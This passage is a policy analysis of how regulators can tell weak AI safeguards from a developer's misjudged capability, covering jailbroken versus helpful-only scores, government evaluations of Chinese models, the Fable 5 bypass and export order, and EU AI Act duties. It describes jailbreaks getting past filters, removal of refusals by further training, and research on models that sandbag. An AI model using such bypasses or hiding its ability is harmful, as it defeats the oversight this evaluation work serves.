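For most direct tests, a helpful-only version is enough, and the developer can keep the weights on its own servers. The regulator still needs to choose the tools, prompts and computing limits, or it will repeat any failure of the developer's own tests to draw out the model's full capabilities. It should also ask how the developer made the helpful-only version and compare that version's score on harmless questions with the public model's. A much lower score for the helpful-only version would suggest that removing the refusals had damaged the model, or that the developer had supplied a different one.

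Access to a model's weights allows more thorough tests but increases the risk of theft. A regulator with this access may not need the newest methods. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that its own techniques require weight access, and that ordinary further training already brings out hidden ability in that setting.

The regulator can download the weights of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss and run any of these tests without asking the developer, although building a filtered twin would still be expensive. For a private model, the regulator needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. Without either, it can challenge a claim about capability only with whatever good answers a jailbroken system gives.

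## Telling weak safeguards from a misjudged capability

A regulator that can test both the deployed system and a helpful-only model can tell weak safeguards from a misjudged capability by comparing four scores on the same tasks. Each score counts only correct, usable answers, so a refusal adds nothing.

- D is the score of the deployed system as it stands.
- J is the score of the deployed system after a bypass.
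- H0 is the score of the helpful-only model as the developer tested it.
- H1 is the score of the helpful-only model as the regulator tested it.

J − D measures the safeguard failure, the performance that the safeguards should have blocked but a bypass released. H1 − H0 measures under-elicitation, the ability that the developer's test missed but the regulator's test found. The two differences share no score, so either can be large while the other is zero.

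The gap between H1 and J is the jailbreak tax, counted here in points. It explains why a bypass so often leaves the capability question open:

J − H0 = (H1 − H0) − (H1 − J)

The jailbroken score (J) exceeds the developer's figure (H0) only if the developer underestimated the model by more than the jailbreak lowers its score. If the developer underestimated the model by 10 points and the jailbreak lowers its score by 15, J is 5 points below H0, and comparing the two doesn't reveal the error.

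A developer can under-elicit a model and still reach the right conclusion about it, as with Meta's cybersecurity tests. Its conclusion is wrong only if H0 is below the capability threshold and H1 is at or above it.

### Three worked cases

These cases are invented. The threshold is 60 points out of 100, and the deployed system refuses almost everything, so D is always 4.

| Case | D | J | H0 | J − D | What the scores show |
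|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 52 | 63 | 48 | The safeguards failed, and the developer had already reported the capability |
| B | 4 | 66 | 48 | 62 | The safeguards failed, and the bypass alone contradicts the developer's figure |
| C | 4 | 40 | 45 | 36 | The safeguards failed, and the capability question stays open until the regulator measures H1 |

In case A, it would be a poor defence for the developer to say that even the jailbroken system scored below 60, because the threshold applies to the model itself and another jailbreak might degrade its performance less. The regulator can conclude that the safeguards failed without establishing H1. It would need to establish H1 only if the developer had also ruled out a higher level of capability, say 80.

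In case B, the regulator can challenge the developer's figure without seeing a helpful-only model, but it should still check that luck doesn't explain the result. On a test of 100 questions, two runs of equally able models would differ by 18 points or more only about one time in a hundred, so the developer's 48 was almost certainly too low. It is less certain that the model crossed the threshold, because a model whose true level was 59 would score 66 or more about one time in ten. A test with more questions would settle whether it did.

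Case C is the hardest. If the model's real level is 45, the jailbreak lowered its score by 11%. If the real level is 64, the jailbreak lowered it by 37.5%. Both are plausible, given the losses that Zhu and colleagues measured. The regulator can narrow the range by measuring how much the same jailbreak lowers the model's score on harmless questions. A 10% loss there would suggest a real level of about 44, and a 35% loss about 62. But the loss varies between tasks, so this test can't replace H1.

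An H1 of 64 would show that the developer had misjudged the model. An H1 of 47 would support the developer, because a two-point difference could easily be chance, and the regulator would have found only a way to bypass the safeguards. If H1 were 56, the developer would have missed some ability but still drawn the right conclusion, with less room for error than it thought.

Even an H1 of 64 doesn't prove the developer was careless if the regulator used prompts or tools that didn't exist at release. The regulator could measure H1 once with the methods the developer had available, to judge the developer's work more fairly, and again with the best current methods, to better gauge today's risk.

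### What must match before scores can be compared

Small differences in how two teams run a test can move a score by as much as the differences in these cases.

| What must match | How a mismatch produces a false finding |
|---|---|
| Model version | The regulator tests a later, stronger version, and an accurate H0 looks too low |
| Tasks and grading | Easier questions or a lenient grader raise the regulator's score, while harder ones hide a real error |
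| Prompts and tools | A browser or better agent software raises the score, and the regulator credits the model alone |
| Computing time and attempts | One side allows more computing or reports its best attempt, the other reports an average |
| Refusals | A supposedly helpful-only version still declines some tasks, so H1 is too low and the developer seems to have been right |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government AI institutes. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria and graders. Whether they should also keep the prompts and settings the same depends on what they want to learn, since the best prompt differs between models.

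The regulator has to change the set-up to find out whether the developer under-elicited the model (H1 − H0), but an unexplained change could also create a false finding. To reduce this risk, it can first repeat the developer's test with the developer's settings. If the result is close to H0, the regulator can change one thing at a time and see which change raises the score. NAAIMES similarly calls for evaluators to record what they changed, why, and how the results changed.

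The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) takes the first of these steps when it tests Chinese models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reproduced the developer's published results on two benchmarks to rule out errors in its own set-up. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. The reproduced scores suggested that compression had not significantly reduced performance.

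Versions of a model that share a name can differ in capability. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes testing one version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and later a newer one. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If a developer had measured the earlier version and a regulator the newer one, they could both have been right. The developer's mistake, if any, would have been to update the model without testing it again.

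The choice of tasks can also change the verdict. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model matches US models about two months older. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on a suite of tasks fixed in advance, some of them unpublished, and found that it performed like a model about eight months older. A threshold set for one collection of tasks therefore means little when a regulator applies it to another.

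Prompts matter less, but they can still decide a close case. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem when Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored well below its published results in their standard set-up, so they added a run with maximum thinking effort. If H1 is clearly below H0, the regulator should suspect a fault in its own test before concluding that the developer was cautious.

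The computing time a model is given can determine whether it reliably solves a task. UK AISI limits each of its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years, and acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest of these tasks every time under the limit, and also solved the sixth every time when UK AISI removed it.

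A developer can't always dismiss such a gap as a mismatch, though. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), an attack simulation using 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Most attackers could afford that. A developer who stopped at 2.5 million tokens and declared the model harmless would have under-elicited it. The regulator could fairly count the gap against the developer, provided it explained that the gap came from extra computing.

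The number of attempts causes similar confusion. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on a simulated corporate break-in with 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but finished all 32 in one of its ten attempts. If a developer reported the average and a regulator reported the best attempt, they would seem to disagree, even though both were describing the same test. Which figure matters depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying after nine failures.

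Trying many jailbreaks and reporting the highest score also inflates J, because the highest score is partly luck. In tests of attacks that hijack AI agents, CAISI used one set of tasks to pick the strongest attack and another to score it, which removes most of that luck. A regulator could choose and score its jailbreak the same way.

### When one test shows both failures

In the cases so far, the bypass and the capability error had separate causes, but they share one if the developer measured H0 on a model that could still refuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer runs 100 tasks. The model solves 40, fails 30 and refuses 30, and the developer reports a score of 40 against a threshold of 60. A regulator then jailbreaks the system, which solves 38 of the 70 tasks it had attempted before and 24 of the 30 it had refused, for a score of 62. This run shows both that the refusals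 can be bypassed and that they had hidden the ability the developer was trying to measure.

The regulator can confirm this by comparing the results task by task. Here, all the gains come from tasks the model had refused. If they came from tasks it had attempted and failed, poor prompts or tools would be the more likely explanation. The developer could also have spotted the problem without a jailbreak by adjusting for refusals, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Counting all 30 refusals as correct would have given a score of 70.

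A model described as helpful-only may still refuse requests. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some cybersecurity tests of Llama 3.1 as running "without guardrails", although the models kept refusing. They propose that a helpful-only model should, at minimum, comply with every request it is able to help with. A regulator can check this by counting refusals in the developer's transcripts before treating H0 as a measurement of capability.

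Publishing a model's weights can also bring the two failures together, because users can run the model without the developer's filters and train away the refusals. UK AISI points out that this loss of control is permanent. The developer can't repair the safeguards on downloaded copies or recall them.

When a model's weights are published, the four scores change in importance. D and J describe only one way of running the model, because whoever downloads it decides what to build around it. H1 comes closest to what an attacker will have. If the developer reported 45 and the regulator strips out the refusals and measures 64, that single test shows both that the refusals did not contain the model's capability and that the developer misjudged it. If the developer had reported 63, the same test would reveal no error about capability. The developer's mistake would have been to publish the weights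 while relying on refusals that any competent user could remove.

A bypass finding alone is almost useless for an open-weight model, because everyone should expect people to remove the model's refusals. It matters mainly if the developer claimed that people couldn't remove them, or for users who only prompt the model and never modify it.

Some private models fall between open-weight models and fully closed ones. In early 2025, according to Bowen and colleagues, Google let customers of its cloud service train Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the training data, which made its safeguards trivial to remove. An attacker could get something close to a helpful-only model without the weights. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, Google could still have restricted or closed the service.

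### The US Center's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI has published tests of more open-weight models than almost any other government body. Just Security counted five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025 and concluded that the models' safeguards are consistently weak. The September 2025 report on DeepSeek, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered three DeepSeek models and four US models on 19 benchmarks. Where CAISI has tested both capability and safeguards, it has reported the results separately.

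| Report and models | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, September 2025: DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 | Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models |
| CAISI, May 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading US models | No results |
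| CAISI, July 2026: GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of 10 tasks that involved developing exploits |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026: Kimi K3 | Above GLM-5.2, but significantly below the leading US models on cyber tasks | Did not stop the model from attempting exploits or simulated attacks |

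The 2025 results don't show that DeepSeek's models were both weaker and more dangerous. R1-0528's 94% response rate measures how often it answered, not how good the answers were, so it can't serve as J. The two headline results also concern different models, since V3.1 was DeepSeek's most capable and R1-0528 its most secure. The politics are another reason for some caution, because the evaluation carried out a White House plan to assess Chinese AI and the Commerce Secretary announced it as proof that "American AI dominates".

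The GLM-5.2 report comes closer to the four-score comparison. CAISI tested capability on versions of the US models with their filters and other outer safeguards switched off, and tested safeguards on the versions available to the public. It left every model's trained refusals in place in both kinds of test, so the capability scores lie somewhere between D and H1. If the US models refused more often than GLM-5.2 during the capability tests, the scores understate their lead.

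Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended on how the request looked. The model refused most of 30 single requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and that jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in its answers. But GLM-5.2 never refused when it worked as an agent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. For such tasks J − D would be about zero, because there were no refusals to bypass. A regulator that looked only at that difference would miss the weakest safeguards, so it also has to check whether D itself is low.

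CAISI's biology test measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the US models and gave more detail. That is good evidence about its refusals, but poor evidence of how much biology it knows.

Kimi K3 had very weak safeguards but only middling capability. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored about 32% on ExploitBench, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI still concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They based this on its one complete break-in, which took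 place in a simulation with no active defenders.

Two of these capability results have some outside support. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on its own set of shorter cyber tasks, but nearer the older Opus 4.5 on a longer simulated attack. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about five months behind on the shorter tasks, while CAISI placed it eight months behind across five subjects. UK AISI did little to tune its set-up to the Chinese models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

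None of this shows that a Chinese developer had underestimated a dangerous capability. Z.ai published no results of its own on cyber capability or safeguards for GLM-5.2, so CAISI had no such claim to test. Where the developers did publish scores, they rated their models higher than CAISI did. DeepSeek rated V4 Pro closer to the leading models than CAISI did, and Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. Both companies were advertising their models, which gives them a reason to choose flattering benchmarks.

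Moonshot has since made a claim about capability that a regulator could test. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. Jailbreaking the model would be a weak test of that claim. A regulator would learn more by removing any refusals, giving the model the same tasks, tools and computing time as Kimi K3, and comparing the scores. It should then measure how much further training it takes to restore the ability, since anyone with the weights could do the same. It should also keep the records in case Moonshot replies that the regulator taught the model to hack.

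## The Fable 5 export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon got past the filters on one of them. Both sides agreed that the underlying model was unusually good at hacking, since Anthropic had announced this. They disagreed about whether the bypass gave ordinary users access to that ability.

### From release to recall

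Anthropic released the models on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It gave the public Fable 5, which would pass cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The headline's "without" is misleading, because Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 behind its filters.

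Anthropic was therefore claiming that the model was dangerous but that safeguards made the risk acceptable. It made only limited promises about those safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that it had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. Testers from the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic itself had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

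Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Shortly after its researchers found the bypass, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials, and President Trump soon approved action against the models. The Wall Street Journal reported this account, which the Washington Examiner cited in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

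Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when the department allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use it, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

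### What the bypass produced

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and says Anthropic is not paying her. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes her description of the tests, which used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws the researchers had planted. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers later got relevant output and turned it into scripts for testing repairs through several manual steps. By this account, they did not show Fable 5 finding an unknown flaw in well-protected software, the ability that had made Mythos alarming.

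Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Those that could identify the same vulnerabilities included Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models Anthropic lists could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the jailbreak experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

The comparison is good evidence that this output gave attackers very little, but much weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have unlocked. A stronger model's success on a task that Haiku 4.5 can also do doesn't show how much of the stronger model's ability the bypass unlocked. Amazon's results would have looked the same whether it unlocked a few routine tasks or everything Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic concluded that the technique "did not expose" any unique Mythos-level capabilities, which is a narrower claim than saying the technique could not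 expose them.

Anthropic also didn't publish how many attempts each model needed, how many false alarms it raised or how much code it had to search. A weak model may recognise a flaw in a short file but miss the same flaw in a large codebase. If Anthropic gave the weaker models an easier version of the task, the comparison would understate how much Fable 5 added.

### The classifier margin and the "minor" label

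Anthropic's filters must handle clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic also blocks requests in the classifier margin, which are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin limits the damage from a weak jailbreak. In an invented example, a filter rates each request's risk from 0 to 100. Ambiguous requests start at 50 and clearly harmful ones at 70, but the filter blocks everything from 30 upwards. A jailbreak that makes requests look 15 points safer lets through those with a true rating below 45, all of them probably harmless. A jailbreak that makes them look 50 points safer also lets through some clearly harmful ones.

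Anthropic put Amazon's bypass in the first group and called it minor. That may be right, but the result doesn't fall clearly within the margin. Anthropic gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, and Fable 5 did find them. Code that demonstrates an exploit seems even closer to being harmful. Anthropic allows for this, saying minor jailbreaks can sometimes extend into ambiguous behaviour.

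Moussouris went further, calling the result "the model working as intended" in a remark to The Atlantic quoted by Willison. Defenders do need help repairing code, but Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to hand much of that work to Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), company officials had also told the administration that the result did not demonstrate a flaw in the safety systems. By 30 June, however, Anthropic had trained a classifier to stop the technique and was describing the result as a bypass, which is accurate even if the consequences were small.

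The margin is a poor measure of danger because Anthropic can move it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains how the company later changed the model's filters to catch fewer harmless biology requests. An answer that would have counted as a minor jailbreak before that change could be ordinary use after it. A regulator therefore has to judge how harmful an answer is separately from whether a filter was supposed to block it.

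### The new classifier

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier stops variations on it. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, unless Anthropic's monitoring stopped them first.

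Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's specialists did not think the original safeguards were generally weak. They could still have thought them insufficient for a model this capable. Anthropic doesn't say whether CAISI reached its view before or after the order.

### The government's reasons

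David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser and co-chair of the president's science and technology council, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post based on conversations with people inside and outside government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

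Sacks said the bypass was serious because it allowed someone to operate a cyber weapon. That would be much graver than what Anthropic and Moussouris describe. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the concern. An anonymous White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate.

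Lutnick gave a different kind of reason. Reuters reports that his letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. His statement withdrawing the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Diversion means a product reaches people who should not have it, and a jailbreak is only one way that can happen.

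Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the decision was based on a phone call and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments happened elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. He didn't say what CAISI had found before the order, so his answer is difficult to weigh against Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

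A minor result could still have been reasonable cause for concern. The public had access to the same weights as Mythos 5's vetted partners, with safeguards as the main barrier, and Amazon's researchers had partly bypassed those safeguards within days of release. Work that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers. UK AISI's separate jailbreak, which its testers extended to long agent tasks, is arguably better evidence for this concern than Amazon's report. None of this shows that the bypass had reached Mythos-level ability, but officials might reasonably have wanted more testing before ruling that out.

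### The security experts' reply

In an open letter on 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked the government to lift the order. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the signatories accepted that models like Mythos are skilled at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that they are "uniquely good" at it. They thought that attackers already had similar tools and that the order would mainly hurt defenders. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of an AI security firm, told Virginia Business that Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding security bugs but only an incremental advance.

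Anthropic, by contrast, still maintained that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and argued that Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from users. If the experts were right, even a complete bypass would have added only modestly to what attackers could do. By Anthropic's account, a complete bypass would have been serious, so its defence depended on this one being narrow. A regulator can't accept both arguments in full, although either would make Amazon's result less alarming.

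### A separate finding about Mythos

The order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. This suggests that officials may have been worried about the capability itself or who had access to it, as well as the bypass, because Mythos 5 had been released without some of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had tested.

They had heard alarming news about the capability. On 11 June, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives a milder account. An anonymous US official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together on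 highly sensitive government systems. The official said the model identified vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

*The Once and Future Fable 4*, a commentary on the episode, argues that some people inside government also misread the result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. The official seems to have been worried more about what Mythos could do to those systems than about a minor gap in Fable 5's filters.

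The NSA test may therefore have influenced the order, but the public evidence doesn't show that the test caused it. Finley does not say that one led to the other, and Reuters' account of Lutnick's letter mentions no such test. The test may not have involved Mythos 5, which was two days old when Warner spoke. Glasswing partners already had an earlier version. The result also would not prove that Anthropic had misjudged its model, because the company took part in the test and had publicly warned about this ability.

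The White House may also have been responding to suspected unauthorised access. A person familiar with the matter told the news site Semafor that it acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when discussing the Fable jailbreak with the company. If the suspicion was correct, the fault lay in the rules on who could use Mythos, and a new classifier on Fable 5 would not fix it.

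The government's history with Anthropic makes its motives harder to judge. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Sacks denied any connection. The government's caution that month also affected OpenAI. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of government-approved partners.

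### The dispute over the legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Kessler told Congress that such letters don't need the interagency review that licence applications go through.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, although the order applied to foreign nationals from all countries. The other is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

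The main legal question is whether using a chatbot counts as receiving an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Fable 5 users receive answers but never see the weights or source code. The department has previously said that potential access alone is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

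The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on many of its answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework at least plausible. Export rules most clearly cover the model weights, but controlling only the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not ordinary users. The government might also argue that answers containing information needed to develop hacking tools are themselves controlled technology. Under that theory, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if the filters failed to block such answers, so the legal argument depends on the same factual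 question as the jailbreak dispute. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

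### What evidence would have settled it

Anthropic had already declared the capability, so Amazon's bypass could not show that Anthropic had missed it. A useful test would have measured how much of Mythos 5's ability a user could get from Fable 5 with the bypass.

Testers could have measured this with hard, unpublished tasks that Mythos 5 can usually complete and Opus 4.8 usually can't. Opus 4.8 is the right baseline because it answers the requests that Fable 5's filters catch. The result would be

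share unlocked = (Fable 5 with bypass − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

Suppose Mythos 5 scored 70 and Opus 4.8 scored 20. If Fable 5 with the bypass scored 22, the bypass would have unlocked 4% of the difference between them, and Anthropic's description would have been fair. If it scored 65, the bypass would have unlocked 90%, and Sacks would have been right to call it serious. The testers would have had to give all three models the same tools and number of attempts, and check that Fable 5's answers had not come from Opus 4.8.

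Moussouris says Amazon's researchers also gave their material to Mythos and Opus, which was a start toward comparing the models. But known and planted flaws that weak models can find would not reveal differences in capability among the three. The tasks also needed to cover several kinds of attack, because a jailbreak that worked on one hard task might fail on another.

This test would not have addressed the other possible reasons for the order. Checking the suspicion that a Chinese group had used Mythos would have required access records, and checking the claim that the model was uniquely dangerous would have required running the same tests on its competitors. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked for much of this evidence in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision,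 whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes requiring the government to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a widely used model. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Under this rule, Lutnick would have had to specify whether the danger came from the bypass, the model's capability or its users, and Anthropic could have contested that claim.

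## Which duty was breached under European Union law

The US export order took effect without a public finding on whether Anthropic had built weak safeguards or misjudged its model's capabilities. The European Commission, by contrast, would have to show which provision of the EU's AI Act a developer had infringed before it could fine the developer over a failed re-test.

The relevant duties cover what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could have a significant impact across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page lists four duties for their developers:

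- (a) evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attacks on the model);
- (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- (c) track, document and report serious incidents;
- (d) give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Articles 50 and 56 of the Act in July 2026 but left the duties in Article 55 unchanged.

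A re-test will mostly concern (a) and (b). A regulator's own jailbreak harms nobody, so it would not normally count as a serious incident under (c). If a criminal used the same jailbreak to cause serious harm, the developer would have to report the incident and analyse its causes, including any safeguards that failed. The EU's Code of Practice interprets duty (d) as mainly covering stolen weights and unauthorised access.

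Neither (a) nor (b) is only about capability or only about safeguards. Adversarial testing under (a) can include attacks on safeguards, and (b) requires developers to assess risks as well as reduce them. The Code separates capability from safeguards more clearly.

### What the Code requires

Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission as one way to comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most capable models. Under the Code, a model's risks include those of versions with few or no safeguards, so a developer can't dismiss a high score on a helpful-only version by pointing out that the public never had access to it.

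Appendix 3.2 requires developers to test capability with state-of-the-art elicitation to minimise the risk of underestimating the model, for example by adjusting its computing time, tools and prompts or by training it further. At a minimum, the elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could achieve and give the model the tools it is likely to have in normal use. The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a developer can't defend a poor test by showing that its competitors' tests were no better. A developer may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

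A higher score in a regulator's re-test is good evidence of a breach only if the regulator's methods existed when the developer ran its own test.

Appendix 3.4 requires testing teams to have enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that could lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates". A developer that counts refusals as wrong answers and reports the low score has underestimated the model's capability in this way. The teams must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". This wording doesn't expressly oblige a developer to build a helpful-only version. But a developer without one still has to meet the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2, which will be difficult if the model keeps refusing.

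Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test their safeguards, including against jailbreaks. The more the decision to release the model relied on those safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. A developer that credibly concluded its model was harmless needs to test its refusals only lightly, but one that relies on filters to contain a dangerous capability, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, must test them much more thoroughly.

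Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the developer releases the model. The word "sufficiently" matters because testers eventually get past nearly every system. The Code doesn't specify how many hours a system should withstand attack, so a regulator has to base its case on how dangerous the model is and how easily its own testers got through. If the developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, refusals alone will rarely meet this standard.

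### One bypass, two possible breaches

Suppose a developer correctly reports that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and relies on filters to prevent this. A regulator's testers get past the filters in 40 minutes with a published jailbreak. The filters were probably not robust enough, which would breach Measure 5.1. If the developer never tried published jailbreaks, it also failed to test the filters properly, which would breach Appendix 3.3. Neither breach would mean that the developer had misjudged the model's capability.

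If the developer found the same weakness in its own tests and released the model anyway, its testing may have been adequate, but its decision to release the model looks worse. If the filters withstood thorough testing and the regulator needed three weeks and a new technique to get past them, the developer may not have breached either provision.

| What the regulator finds | Code provision | Duty in Article 55(1) |
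|---|---|---|
| The safeguards were too easy to bypass for a model this dangerous | Measure 5.1 | (b), mitigating risk |
| The developer had not tested them against realistic attacks | Appendix 3.3 | (a), adversarial testing |
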